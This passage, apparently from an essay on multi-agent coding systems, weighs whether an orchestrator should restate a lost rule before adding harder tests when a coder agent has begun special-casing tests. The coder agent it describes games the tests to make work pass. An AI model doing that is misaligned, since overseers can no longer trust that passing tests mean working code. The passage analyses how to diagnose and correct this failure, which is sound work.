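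This order should change if the coder began special-casing only because its instructions contradicted the tests, since restoring the lost rule then removes its reason to cheat. Harder tests in the meantime might only produce more elaborate special cases. The orchestrator should therefore restate the rule to the coder before the new tests go into use, although someone can already be writing them. The handover notes and the code history can show whether the rule was lost before the special-casing began. Nobody has compared these sequences in an experiment, so the case for either order rests on how the failures seem to cause each other.
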